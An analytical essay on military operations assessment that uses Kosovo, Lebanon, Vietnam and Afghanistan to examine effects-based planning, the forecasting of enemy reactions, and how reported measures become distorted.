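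The headquarters listed eight essential tasks and asserted that accomplishing all of them would accomplish the mission, a very large claim about cause. For each task it wrote a five-level scale in each of four areas, making 32 scales in all: security, governance, social and economic life, and relations with neighbouring countries. Each command graded only the scales that bore on its own work, justified its grades in writing, and described the main obstacles and opportunities. Its commander also sent a less formal personal assessment directly to the highest level of command.

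The staff put all the grades for a task on one slide, along with the level definitions and the commands' verbatim comments. They analyzed the results mainly by comparing the commands' answers, and differences between commanders became topics for a quarterly conference. A single national average would have hidden those differences.

ALSSA prints a set of illustrative levels for the task of securing two areas. They describe conditions in the areas and not coalition activity, as they should. But they don't always meet the manual's requirement that every situation fit one level and only one:

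- An area that is fully secure but at moderate risk of slipping back has no security level. The top level requires minimal risk, and the three below it describe areas that are only partly secure.
- An area where every key official is present but their actions significantly undermine security fits level 4 for attendance and level 2 for conduct. The definitions join the two conditions with "and/or", so either grade is defensible.
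- The scale for neighbouring countries jumps from a moderately negative role at level 2 to a minimally positive one at level 3. A neutral neighbour has no level.

Two honest commanders could grade the same place differently because of the wording. Participants might have noticed this during the discussion at the conference, and the written justifications would have helped.

A deeper difficulty is that choosing a security level requires forecasting what the enemy will do, because the levels differ mainly in the risk that an area will revert to enemy control. The staff could have tested those forecasts by checking later whether the areas with the lowest stated risk had stayed secure more often than the others. ALSSA reports no such check. Its account supports the claim that the method made commanders compare and explain their views, but it contains no evidence about whether the grades were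 right.

### Cause as a planning assumption

ALSSA's rule on cause is the clearest break with Joint Forces Command's attempt to compute effects. ALSSA tells staffs to treat the link from an action to its intended effect "like a planning assumption" and to keep validating it. In military planning, planners accept an assumption as true without positive proof because they cannot continue without it. If it proves false, the plan may have to change.

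Like McCormick in 2010, ALSSA regards a plan as a set of causal hypotheses and assessment as a test of them. It also warns that staffs are poorly placed to test their own plans. When the changes they planned for appear, they naturally credit the plan, even though allies, neutral groups, the enemy and the weather may also have contributed.

One of the manual's sample charts shows attacks falling as patrols increase, then rising again at the start of the traditional summer fighting season. If the extra patrols had begun in autumn, attacks might have fallen anyway. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would remove some of the seasonal effect, but not the effects of other changes during the year.

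The appendix recommends that assessors ask questions that could prove them wrong, consider several explanations, and argue against the one they prefer. In its example, enemy air defences are firing at stealth aircraft more often, and the staff suspects that enemy radars have improved. The assessors should ask whether the enemy is using radar to track the aircraft. The enemy might have spotters near the airbase, in which case attacking the radars would achieve little.

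When the evidence shows only that an action and a change occurred together, ALSSA allows the staff to make a recommendation, provided it states the uncertainty. This is sensible, since a commander can use an opportunity without knowing what produced it. If enemy patrols have disappeared from a road, he can send supplies along it. But he needs to know the cause when he decides whether to continue the operation that supposedly cleared it.

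The rule does not assign probabilities to assumptions, so a staff can easily overlook how much doubt builds up along a chain like the one in the port closure example. Giving each assumption a rough probability range would show that doubt without implying that the result is exact.

The manual also sets no general test for when an assumption has failed, so a staff can "continually validate" a link for months and explain away each disappointing report. The staff would do better to write down beforehand what it expects to see, by what date, and what would make it abandon the assumption. ALSSA provides most of what this requires, including baselines, thresholds and dates, but its own worked example doesn't connect them.

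### Repairing the air superiority example

The new appendix uses an operation to win air superiority near an enemy capital as an example of how tasks, effects and measures fit together. Air superiority means enough control of the air to operate there without serious interference. The task is to attack enemy airfields, and the effect is "Enemy air forces are degraded to less than 30%" near the capital by a stated phase of the campaign.

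The measures do not fit the effect, although each is numbered under its effect or task and each effect under the objective. None of the five MOEs includes the 30 per cent threshold or specifies what the enemy must have less than 30 per cent of. One counts contacts with enemy forces of platoon size or larger, and a platoon is a ground unit of a few dozen soldiers. Others record the enemy's "momentum" and the number of pessimistic signals that enemy units send each other. The count of enemy combat patrols could be an air measure if it means fighter patrols. But the same five measures appear a few pages earlier in the list for City A and seem to have been copied from there.

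The MOPs have faults too. One measures the change in the number of attack sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), which does not show whether the force flew the missions its commander ordered. The other measures how often coalition sensors tracked enemy aircraft. This would fall if the enemy flew less, so it reflects the enemy's activity at least as much as the coalition's performance. All the measures also use the end of the second phase as their baseline. If the coalition had already been bombing the airfields by then, the baseline would include that damage, and the measured decline would be smaller than the real one.

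The example is easy to fix. The version below uses invented figures, and its baseline is the average for the two weeks before the first attack.

| Part | ALSSA's version | Repaired version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the airfield attacks | Change in the number of attack sorties | Sorties flown, as a share of the 210 ordered | 200 flown, or 95 per cent |
| Effect wanted | Enemy air forces below 30 per cent | Enemy sorties near the capital below 30 per cent of the baseline of 50 a day | Fewer than 15 a day needed |
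| Effectiveness | Five measures without a threshold | Enemy sorties a day, averaged over a week | 20 a day, or 40 per cent: not achieved |

The commander now knows that his force has flown nearly all the sorties he ordered, but that the effect has not yet occurred. A fuller measure of performance (MOP) would also record how many bombs hit the runways and shelters, because a count of sorties doesn't measure how well they were flown.

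The large fall from 50 to 20 may be due to the bombing, or the enemy may be saving its aircraft for a later battle. To find out which before asking for more bombing, the staff needs a second MOE, the number of enemy aircraft still able to fly. Suppose the enemy began with 100 aircraft, each flying once every two days, for the baseline of 50 sorties a day. If the bombing has destroyed aircraft and the survivors fly as often as before, about 40 should be left. If the enemy is holding back, there might be 90, each flying less than half as often.

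A third possibility is that the enemy still has 90 aircraft and wants to fly them, but bomb craters are keeping most of them on the ground. The attacks are then working, but only until repair crews fill the craters. Photographs of the runways would help to distinguish this from the enemy deliberately saving its aircraft. Counting the aircraft may be harder if they are in concrete shelters, and an honest estimate would then be a range.

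The right decision depends on which of the three explanations is true. If 40 aircraft are left, more attacks on the same targets should soon bring the enemy below 15 sorties a day. If craters are the cause, the coalition has to keep attacking the runways. If the enemy is saving 90 aircraft, the coalition needs fighters ready for the day all 90 appear, when they could fly 45 sorties at the old rate.

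Even the repaired threshold could mislead the commander. The manual's glossary treats reaching a threshold as a sign of success and a chance to move resources elsewhere. If the average falls to 14 a day the following week, the effect as written will have occurred, and the staff could recommend sending the bombers to another front. But the enemy might still have 90 aircraft and need only wait for the bombers to leave.

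## Can an enemy's reaction be predicted well enough to plan on it?

Mattis and the airmen he criticised agreed that a commander should care what an attack changes as well as what it hits. A bomb on a power station, for example, may cause physical damage, then a loss of function, then a change in what the enemy's forces do and finally a political concession. The two sides disagreed about the stage at which a staff's forecast of these effects becomes no better than a guess.

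A forecast is worth planning on only if it is more accurate than a guess from the base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Someone who knows only that three governments in ten have given in under bombing can answer "30 per cent" every time without studying the enemy.

| Stage | Example | What the forecaster has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Bombs wreck the turbines | How accurate the bombs are and how strong the building is |
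| Loss of function | The capital has no electricity | The layout of the grid, its spare lines and who owns generators |
| Change in military behaviour | Air defence crews stop firing | What the crews need, what their orders are and how they will adapt |
| Political concession | The government accepts the attacker's terms | What the leader fears, what he expects next and who could overthrow him |

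The last two stages depend on people who can see the attack and choose how to respond. These stages can also happen out of order, since a government may give in while its army is still fighting much as before.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999, after the country's president, Slobodan Milosevic, refused to sign the Rambouillet Agreement. The agreement would have ended Serbian control of Kosovo, a province with an ethnic Albanian majority, and let in a NATO-led force. That day the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said in an interview quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aim was achievable "within a relatively short period of time". Many allied leaders expected Milosevic to accept terms within days, according to *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a RAND study for the US Air Force.

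NATO's opening raids mostly targeted Serbian air defences. Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016) compares them to two short American operations of 1998: four days of bombing in Iraq alongside Britain, and a cruise missile attack on suspected terrorist sites in Afghanistan and Sudan. A few days of such raids could change Milosevic's mind only if he had doubted that NATO would attack at all. But according to Hosmer, he already expected to be bombed and thought the bombing would be brief and mild. The light opening raids gave him no reason to change that forecast.

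Milosevic's other forecasts were wrong. He thought that expelling Kosovo's Albanians would make the bombing look counterproductive, that casualties would turn Western voters against the war, and that Russia would stand by him. Serbian forces drove some 700,000 refugees into Macedonia and Albania, which hardened NATO's terms. Russia eventually endorsed NATO's main demands.

NATO's results varied by stage. Its aircraft destroyed fixed targets and blacked out parts of Belgrade. They also made the Serbian army disperse and hide, which would have weakened it against an invasion. But the army could still fight the Albanian guerrillas and expel civilians, whom NATO had launched the strikes partly to protect, according to Time. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, after 71 days, and the bombing stopped a week later, after the 78 days usually cited. Most NATO leaders had been too optimistic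 in March, but by June they feared he would hold out even longer than he did.

The Serbian public's reaction also reversed. At first people rallied behind Milosevic, and a measure of morale in early April would have shown the bombing strengthening him. After about a month they grew tired and frightened, and party leaders began to call for a settlement. Hosmer thinks this made it safe for Milosevic to make a concession that might have driven him from power before the war. To forecast this, planners would have had to predict both the defiance and roughly when it would fade.

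Writers still disagree about why he yielded:

| Source | Main reason | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosmer | He feared that NATO, with Russia's acquiescence, would destroy the rest of Serbia's infrastructure | He and his officials said so, and the bombing was already getting heavier | A leader who has given in has reason to claim that he saved his people from something worse |
| Responsible Statecraft | His army was in growing danger and a NATO invasion looked plausible | Moscow apparently expected an invasion, which helped turn it against him | Most of the army's armour and artillery survived, and Serbian officials did not give its losses as a major reason |
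| Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* | He was taking part in a Russian plan to keep north-eastern Kosovo for Serbia | Russian troops reached Pristina, and Moscow planned to fly in more until neighbouring countries refused it their airspace | The motive is inferred from what Russia did after he had yielded |

Hosmer's account is the best documented, though the fear of invasion may have influenced Milosevic through its effect on Moscow. Each explanation would lead a planner to do something different next time: bomb power stations, mass troops on the border, or negotiate with the enemy's ally. NATO used most of its weapons on purely military targets. If Hosmer is right that these attacks put little pressure on Milosevic, NATO won mainly through the smaller part of its effort.

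### Lebanon, 2006

Israel later treated Kosovo as a precedent. Matthews (2008), in *We Were Caught Unprepared*, a study published by the US Army, repeats a report that Israeli officials told US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that Kosovo had taken about 70 days and that they needed half as long, 35. Their war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite militia and political party, lasted 34 days but did not produce the result they expected.

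Three months before the war, Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, the first air force officer to lead Israel's general staff, had signed a new doctrine. It drew on EBO and on Systemic Operational Design, an Israeli planning method that borrowed terms from French philosophy, literary theory and architecture. One aim was to create a "consciousness of victory" among Israelis and a "cognitive perception of defeat" in the enemy. Ron Tira, a reserve officer in the air force's campaign planning department, told Matthews that many experienced officers could not understand half of the document. He added that a commander ordered to make the enemy feel "distress" cannot judge how well he is doing.

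On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed the border, killed three Israeli soldiers and captured two. Halutz proposed heavy air strikes on Hezbollah's forces and leaders and on "symbolic" Lebanese targets. He predicted that Hezbollah would leave southern Lebanon and disarm, either because the Lebanese government forced it to or because it collapsed as a military organisation. Shimon Naveh, the retired general who had devised Systemic Operational Design, told Matthews that nobody really believed the government could apply such pressure. An earlier plan had paired two or three days of bombing with a call-up of reserves, so that the army could invade if necessary. Halutz rejected the invasion plan.

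Just after midnight, Israeli aircraft destroyed 54 launchers for Hezbollah's long-range rockets. Halutz reportedly telephoned Prime Minister Ehud Olmert to say that they had won the war, inferring victory directly from the physical damage. But Hezbollah's short-range rockets continued to hit northern Israel, about a hundred a day.

Hezbollah had spent six years preparing for this kind of attack. It had built nearly 600 ammunition and weapons bunkers in the south and dug decoys in view of Israeli drones. Each unit could use only three bunkers, and no commander knew where all of them were. According to Tira, Hezbollah knew that Israel wanted to produce effects on its "systems", so it organised itself into cells that hardly depended on one another. A diagram of its nodes and links would have shown few links worth cutting, and Warden's rings were a poor model of it.

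When bombing did not stop the rockets, Halutz tried to create a sense of defeat in Hezbollah with limited ground raids. He chose the town of Bint Jbeil because Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had given a victory speech there in 2000. Halutz ordered the northern commander, Udi Adam, to take it with one battalion. Adam objected that the old quarter alone had more than 5,000 houses. On 26 July Hezbollah ambushed the battalion and killed nine Israeli soldiers. Israeli newspapers asked whether the army had failed, so the raid did more to create a sense of defeat in Israel than in Hezbollah.

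Nasrallah had misjudged his enemy too. He admitted after the war that capturing the soldiers had been a terrible mistake, because he had not expected such a massive response.

Other Israelis made better forecasts. Before the war, the air force had said that it could not operate effectively against short-range rockets. On 14 July, two days into the fighting, Israeli intelligence concluded that the current plan would bring diminishing returns within days, and would neither free the captured soldiers nor cut rocket fire below a hundred a day. This specific forecast about an enemy with free will was broadly correct. It was also easier to make than Halutz's, because it depended only on Hezbollah continuing to do what it was already doing. Lebanon is therefore better evidence that leaders can ignore a sound forecast when they prefer another plan than that nobody can predict an enemy.

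### Was the doctrine to blame?

Matthews considers Israel's reliance on EBO, Systemic Operational Design and air power a root cause of its problems. Mattis relied heavily on Matthews's study in 2008, and called effects-based thinking an intellectual "Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

Henriksen (2012), in *A Misapplied and Overextended Example*, replies that EBO played only a secondary part. He points out that Avi Kober, another of Mattis's sources, gave nine reasons for the army's poor performance, including years of policing duty in the Palestinian territories, a centralised supply system, poor generalship and inexperienced politicians. Two of the nine come close to EBO: misguided ideas about a revolution in military technology, and the notion of controlling territory instead of capturing it.

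The official Israeli inquiry, the Winograd Commission (2008), supports much of this reply. It found that Israel had two reasonable options, a short and painful blow from a distance or a large ground operation to clear southern Lebanon. The government went to war without choosing between them and put off the choice for weeks. The army did not prepare for a large ground offensive until the first week of August. Giora Eiland, who had led Israel's National Security Council until shortly before the war, told Henriksen that EBO "was not the problem" and that the politicians had never said what they wanted to achieve.

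But indecision and doctrine are hard to separate, because a government that believes bombing will make the enemy collapse has less reason to decide whether to invade. The commission also says that some senior officers and politicians "entertained a baseless hope" that the air force could prove decisive. Eyal Ben-Reuven, deputy commander in the north, told Henriksen that Halutz had offered Olmert a way to fight from the air with few or no casualties. Halutz denies this and says Israel had adopted only parts of EBO. Both generals had their own records to defend. Matthews and Henriksen also published with their own sides of the debate, Matthews with the US Army and Henriksen, an air force officer, in the US Air Force's journal.

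Mattis gave the war in Lebanon too much weight as a test of the whole planning method. The war is much stronger evidence against predicting that a militia will disarm because aircraft have hit its launchers, a prediction that would have been wrong under any doctrine.

Halutz later described a different aim: to make Hezbollah "think 10 times" before another such raid. Nasrallah's admission gives this some support, but Henriksen notes that this aim was not clear as a strategy when Israel went to war. If a staff can name its intended effect after the fighting, it can usually choose one that occurred.

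### Evidence from many campaigns

Two wars are too few to give a base rate. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the University of Chicago political scientist Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns. He concluded that bombing makes governments give in when it defeats their military strategy, but that attacks on their economy, people or leaders do not. In a later article, he argues that modern aircraft can sometimes do most of the fighting, provided they attack the enemy's forces in the field, which is the opposite of what Warden had advised.

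Kosovo shows how much such a finding depends on the interpretation of each case. The war counts against Pape's theory if Milosevic feared for Serbia's power stations, but in its favour if he feared an invasion. *Bombing to Win*, an Air University essay on the theory, raises a similar problem with the Second World War. Germany did not surrender until the Red Army held Berlin. If coercion means making an enemy give in before he is beaten, destroying Germany's armies did not coerce it either.

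The cases are also a biased sample. Leaders who give in easily tend to do so when threatened, so the attacker never has to bomb them. The governments that are bombed are the more stubborn ones, so their record will understate how well threats of bombing work.

Public reactions are no easier to summarise. The Stimson Center (2026), writing about the American air war against Iran, argues that a century of bombing has reliably produced solidarity instead of rebellion. The Serbian public fit that description for about a month, then grew weary, though it did not overthrow Milosevic during the war. The Hoover Institution's *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?* warns that historical cases give no universal answers because so much depends on the details. That is a good reason to adjust the base rate for each case, but a planner who ignores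 it altogether can easily repeat the mistake of March 1999.

In *Does Coercive Bombing Work?*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Hy Rothstein suggests that leaders keep returning to coercive bombing because it looks cheap and seems to require little commitment, which appeals to rich democracies worried about casualties. Halutz and Ben-Reuven both described Israeli politicians in 2006 in much the same way. Leaders who already want to avoid a ground war may not look hard at a forecast that they can avoid one.

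### How accurate are forecasters?

Mattis and the airmen argued about how well an enemy's reaction can be predicted. Forecasting research offers a way to measure this, and usually uses the Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If three governments in ten give in, someone who says 30 per cent every time scores 0.21. A staff that says 90 per cent every time does much worse, at 0.57.

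Political experts have often done badly on such tests. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and simple statistical rules beat them. Later results were more encouraging. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, Tetlock's team identified a small group of "superforecasters" who kept their lead from year to year. The tournament's questions were precise and mostly had deadlines within a year.

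So political choices are partly predictable, at least over short periods and when the question is clear. A forecast can be more accurate than the base rate even though, as Mattis rightly said, free will rules out certainty.

Language models have improved quickly at the same task. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models and people on their forecasts of future events, including some questions drawn from counts of armed clashes. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). From the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so the gap may already have closed.

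ForecastBench mostly tests whether forecasters can predict if an event will happen, but a planner needs to know how much more likely the event becomes if his side acts. The enemy may also be trying to defeat that forecast, as Hezbollah did. Past wars are poor tests of a language model because its training text probably includes the outcomes in Kosovo and Lebanon.

### What would settle the argument

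The two sides agree about the first and last steps in the causal chain, the physical effects of an attack and the enemy's reaction. Mattis accepted that effects-based methods work on power grids, and Deptula accepted that the enemy may react in unforeseen ways. Some airmen were cautious early on. Steblin (1997) favoured planning by effects in *Targeting for Effect*, an Air War College paper, but advised scepticism about claims that it could defeat an enemy without ground and naval forces. He also warned that targeting modelled on the 1991 war suited only industrialised enemies.

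They disagree most about military behaviour, the third stage. Both wars suggest that some of it is predictable. Serbian troops and Hezbollah each responded to precision bombing by hiding and spreading out, as a staff could reasonably have expected. Forecasts that the enemy would stop what he was doing were much less accurate. They also disagree about what to do at the fourth stage. Mattis wanted commanders to stop planning on predicted reactions, but every ultimatum relies on such a prediction, even if nobody writes it down.

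A fair test would require staffs to record, before an operation, the probability of each intended effect occurring by a stated date. Someone outside the staff would score the forecasts afterwards and average the scores separately for each stage. In Kosovo, a forecast of "80 per cent that Milosevic accepts the terms by 31 March" would have scored 0.64. Without the date, the same forecast would eventually have counted as correct.

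The earlier stages would produce results quickly, because one campaign may include hundreds of targets. Targets on the same grid tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent targets. Political concessions are much rarer. A forecaster with some skill might say 50 per cent in half of all cases and 10 per cent in the rest, with figures that are right on average. Her expected score would be 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 expected for someone who always says 30 per cent. That lead would be twice its typical random error after about seventy cases. Pape had a little over thirty campaigns from about eighty years of air power. Staffs could reach seventy sooner by also scoring forecasts about smaller demands, such as whether a government will release a prisoner or withdraw from a border post.

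The staff should also forecast what will happen if it does nothing. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance that enemy aircraft stay on the ground if it bombs their airfields, and 50 per cent if it doesn't. It can score only one of those forecasts in each case, but over time it would collect scores for both kinds. Commanders will tend to bomb where the forecast looks best, which biases the comparison. Where several airfields are equally urgent, the staff could reduce that bias by choosing at random which to attack first. If its forecasts of the enemy's military behaviour then beat the base rate, the airmen would have a good case for planning on them. Otherwise, staffs should plan on predicted effects only where Mattis allowed it, for power grids and railways.

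## Do measures stay honest once decisions depend on them?

Scoring a staff's forecasts works only if somebody truthfully records what happened next. In most wars, the people who keep that record are also judged on it. Critics of American assessment have disagreed since Vietnam about what to do. Some think staffs keep choosing the wrong measures and need better ones. Others think almost any measure becomes unreliable once promotions, budgets or a commander's public case depend on it.

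Bad assessment has at least four causes, and a cure for one often does nothing for the others:

| What goes wrong | Would honest reporters prevent it? | Would a better measure prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staffs count what is easy to count | No | Yes, if somebody can collect it |
| Commanders credit their own action for a change | No | No, because they need to know what would have happened without the action |
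| Analysts do arithmetic that the data cannot support | No | Only if the new measure has a real unit, such as attacks |
| People bend the reports by which others judge them | Yes | Partly, if the new measure is harder to bend |

### Counting what is easy

American commanders began to treat the number of enemy dead as a measure of success during the Korean War, according to a chapter by Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine intelligence officer, in *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO collection edited by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues. While General Douglas MacArthur's forces were moving up the peninsula, they could measure progress by the ground they gained. In 1951, after China had entered the war, the United States settled for wearing the enemy down until it negotiated. The Army then had little ground to gain, so it reported the number of enemy killed instead.

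Mushen and Schroden explain that from 1966 the American headquarters in Saigon used the body count to look for a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. Suppose the enemy recruits 8,000 fighters a month and loses 6,000, so its army grows by 2,000. If American units overstate the dead by half, headquarters records 9,000 deaths and concludes that the army is shrinking by 1,000 a month. Even with a perfect count of the dead, headquarters would have to estimate the number of recruits. Mushen and Schroden think the strategy was the deeper problem, because an accurate body count would only have measured progress in a failing plan.

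General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, sent his superiors long assessments full of such figures. In his assessment for September 1967, he reported that aircraft had moved 33,970 South Vietnamese troops around one region, and that the Viet Cong in one sector had lost 75 more weapons than in August. Other reports listed the bars of soap that troops had given to villagers. Connable objects that the weapons figure means little unless the reader knows how many fighters the Viet Cong had and whether such losses were pushing them towards defeat.

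Staffs choose figures like these because they are available. In *Measuring Performance and Effectiveness in Irregular Warfare* (2009), Sotire, a Marine Corps major, compares such staffs to a drunk who looks for his wallet under a street lamp because the light is better there than in the alley where he lost it. One American measure of long-term stability in Afghanistan was the number of schools built, which rose with every new building whether or not anyone taught in it. An analyst from the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies wars, pointed out that many existing schools were too small for their pupils and lacked heating, furniture and skilled teachers.

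War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* lists other figures that the American military has collected, including munitions expended and dollars spent on development. Both are measures of performance, which a command can raise by bombing and spending more. By 2011, units in Afghanistan had to report more than 2,000 different figures, a senior assessment officer in Kabul estimated. RAND researchers interviewed about 300 NATO officials who produced or received assessments of the war, and Connable reports that none called the process useful or relevant to decisions.

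This is the failure that better measures can fix. The British analysts fixed it when they judged merchant-ship guns by ships saved instead of aircraft shot down, using reports that already existed.

### Taking credit for a change

A good measure shows that something changed, but it may not show why. In McCormick's example, a cock crows at every dawn, but its crowing does not show what makes the sun rise.

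His military example is a plan to send out more foot patrols, on the theory that patrols make people safer and that violence then falls. Suppose attacks in the patrolled district drop from 40 a month to 30, while attacks in a similar district without extra patrols drop from 40 to 32. The patrols probably account for only about two of the ten fewer attacks, but the commander will be inclined to credit them with all ten. Commanders also tend to send troops where the last month was worst, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a more ordinary one whatever the troops do.

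A measure can also make a successful project look like a failure. McCormick cites a RAND guidebook's warning that successful reconstruction projects attract insurgent attacks, so violence may rise because a project is working. A staff that judged the project by nearby attacks would cancel it.

According to Mushen and Schroden, NATO analysts in Bosnia in the 1990s judged how close towns were to normal life by comparing them with one that the recent violence had largely spared. This gave them a standard for "normal", but to estimate what NATO had contributed, they would have needed to compare similar towns where NATO was doing less.

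### Averages that depend on the labels

Suppose a staff grades each district on security and on governance, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The grades have an order but no unit, so the staff could write the top grade as 8 instead of 4 without changing what any officer observed.

| District | Security | Governance | Average | Average if the top grade is written as 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
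| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is doing better than A with the first set of labels but worse with the second. The districts have not changed, so the reversal comes from the labels alone.

Some comparisons hold under any relabelling that keeps the grades in order. To find them, the staff lists each district's grades from lowest to highest and compares them place by place. A district with grades of 2 and 3 ranks below B under any such labels, because its lower grade is worse than B's and its higher grade is no better. This method can't rank A against B, because A has both the worst grade and the best. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much excellent governance is worth in a district with terrible security. A commander can reasonably make that decision, but a staff that averages the grades makes it for him, probably without noticing.

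Trends have the same weakness. If, over a year, two of ten districts rise from grade 1 to 2 and one falls from 4 to 3, the average rises by 0.1 and the staff reports progress. If the top grade were numbered 8 instead of 4, the same fall would subtract five points instead of one, the average would drop by 0.3, and the staff would report a setback.

The coalition headquarters in Afghanistan used weighted averages in its first formal assessment system, in 2009. The head of the assessment group at the time said, "Our metrics suck." Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at CNA who later helped redesign the system, writes in Williams and colleagues' collection that the averages hid causes and effects. The weights were also another set of numbers that the staff had to choose.

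A staff can avoid this fault by reporting how many districts have each grade, which requires no arithmetic beyond counting. Neither honest reporting nor a better choice of what to grade helps with it.

### Body counts and hamlet grades

In Vietnam, commanders needed a high body count and a good ratio of enemy dead to their own. Soldiers and Marines died on missions to count bodies, and officers who had lost men that way became unwilling to send more. Many reported invented figures instead. Some also counted civilians. Connable quotes Philip Caputo, a Marine platoon leader, who gave the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC."

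The Hamlet Evaluation System was meant to measure whether the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside, which was closer to the purpose of the war. The CIA and the Pentagon developed it for CORDS, the American office responsible for pacification, which meant making villages secure and tying them to the government. Every month, the senior American adviser in each district filled in a worksheet on every hamlet, rating it on things such as security, government influence and economic development. Two Vietnamese sources and two from the allied side helped him. Analysts turned the answers into scores and combined those for about 12,000 hamlets into one national figure.

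The adviser could not have rated his hamlets properly. He might be responsible for 50 of them or more than 200. At one a day, 50 hamlets would take him seven weeks, and he also had to run a combat operations centre, advise his Vietnamese counterpart and call in air and artillery support. A 1968 handbook for advisers in Quang Nam province lists those duties but does not mention the hamlet ratings.

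Pentagon analysts knew much of this. They assumed that an adviser could rate only a few of the 18 main indicators from what he saw himself, and that most advisers could not visit all their hamlets in a month. Some advisers entered "whatever seemed reasonable". Officials still reported changes in the national figure to a hundredth of a percentage point, which is roughly one hamlet in the whole country if each hamlet counts equally.

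Advisers also hesitated to lower a grade, because a drop could bring an investigation from above. Even a small reluctance is enough to create a false trend. Suppose five of every hundred hamlets improve each month and five get worse. If advisers report all the improvements but only three of the setbacks, the record shows a net gain of two hamlets a month, or 24 a year, although the countryside is no safer.

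The national rating rose slowly and steadily from 1967, and by 1972 it showed more than 90 per cent of the countryside as pacified. But advisers reported that the Viet Cong quietly controlled many top-rated hamlets, and that an American who spent the night in some of them might not survive.

That is good evidence that some grades were wrong, but it doesn't show how many. Reluctant advisers and real progress would both produce a steady rise. Connable believes that fabrication was common but accepts that nobody can prove how widespread it was. South Vietnam's defeat in 1975 doesn't settle the matter either, because the country fell to a conventional invasion, which hamlet ratings did not measure.

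Some later researchers have valued the ratings more highly. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher, whom Connable quotes, described them in 2009 as the only systematic local record of a civil war over so large an area and so long a period. If an adviser was too generous to all his hamlets, his grades could still show which were safer. Officials cared most about the national total, which was also the figure most distorted by general optimism.

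### Coloured districts and missing attacks

In about 2009, the ISAF Joint Command, the coalition's operational headquarters in Afghanistan, introduced a similar model for whole districts. It asked the regional commands to rate each district on three to six conditions, and turned the results into coloured maps. For a district to count as actively supporting the government, more than 70 per cent of its people had to accept the legitimacy of the government, or of traditional local leaders who did not oppose it. Open support for the government had to be routine, and a large majority had to be satisfied with matters such as food, health and personal safety.

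A regional command could not learn this from patrol reports. A random poll of 100 people in a district has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it could not reliably tell 70 per cent from 65. Afghanistan had roughly 400 districts, and polling them all even this crudely would take 40,000 interviews each time, many in places where an interviewer might be killed. The colours therefore depended heavily on the judgement of the commands running operations in those same districts.

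Connable thinks officials invented less data in Afghanistan and Iraq than in Vietnam, but some admitted doing so at large official meetings between 2009 and 2012. They said they were answering demands for figures that they had no reasonable way to collect. Mushen and Schroden find that some senior commanders chose measures and shaped assessments to match the message they wanted to give politicians and the public.

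The best-known statistical error of the war in Afghanistan came from incomplete data rather than invented figures. In early 2013, the coalition reported that enemy attacks had fallen by 7 per cent in 2012, then removed the figure from its website. When the Associated Press asked about it in February, the coalition said that the number of attacks had not changed and that its database had left out some that Afghan forces had reported. The next month, it stopped publishing such counts.

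The omission is a case of counting what is easy, since the coalition recorded its own soldiers' reports more reliably than the Afghans'. As Afghan forces took over the fighting, a growing share of attacks would have reached the coalition through the Afghan reports. Recorded attacks could then fall because of the handover, the policy that the coalition wanted the figures to support.

Honest mistakes can also bias the record if staffs check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. The coalition published a fall of 7 per cent, which everybody had hoped to see, but a sudden rise of the same size would probably have led analysts to recheck the database within days.

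### Iran, 2026

During the American air war against Iran in 2026, officials described the country's missile forces as destroyed. According to press reports, the CIA estimated that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers.

These seemingly incompatible statements may refer to different things. "Missile forces" can include factories, fuel, stored missiles, fixed sites and crews as well as mobile launchers. If a tunnel entrance collapses in front of a launcher, an analyst who counts vehicles would record the launcher as intact, while one who counts launches would record it as out of action. Deptula made a similar point about Iraq's power stations in 1991. If Iran could hardly fire anything, the officials' claim was closer to the truth than it appears from the 75 per cent figure.

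But a launcher that is only trapped can return to service once somebody digs it out. If three-quarters of the launchers survived, "destroyed" at best described what Iran could do that week. A fall in launches would not prove the claim either, since Iran might have been saving its missiles.

The officials had a campaign to defend, which is a reason to trust the CIA figure more than theirs. But the CIA figure is still an estimate, and whoever gave it to reporters may also have had a motive. An outsider cannot tell from the two statements whether someone distorted a report or the two sides used different measures. Officials could have removed much of the doubt by saying what they had counted, how many launchers Iran had before the war, and whether the damaged ones could be repaired.

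### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is a general reason to expect this kind of trouble. It holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when somebody uses it for control. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. A central bank may notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in circulation, and try to control spending by controlling money. Banks and borrowers then find other ways to lend and pay, and the old relationship weakens. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

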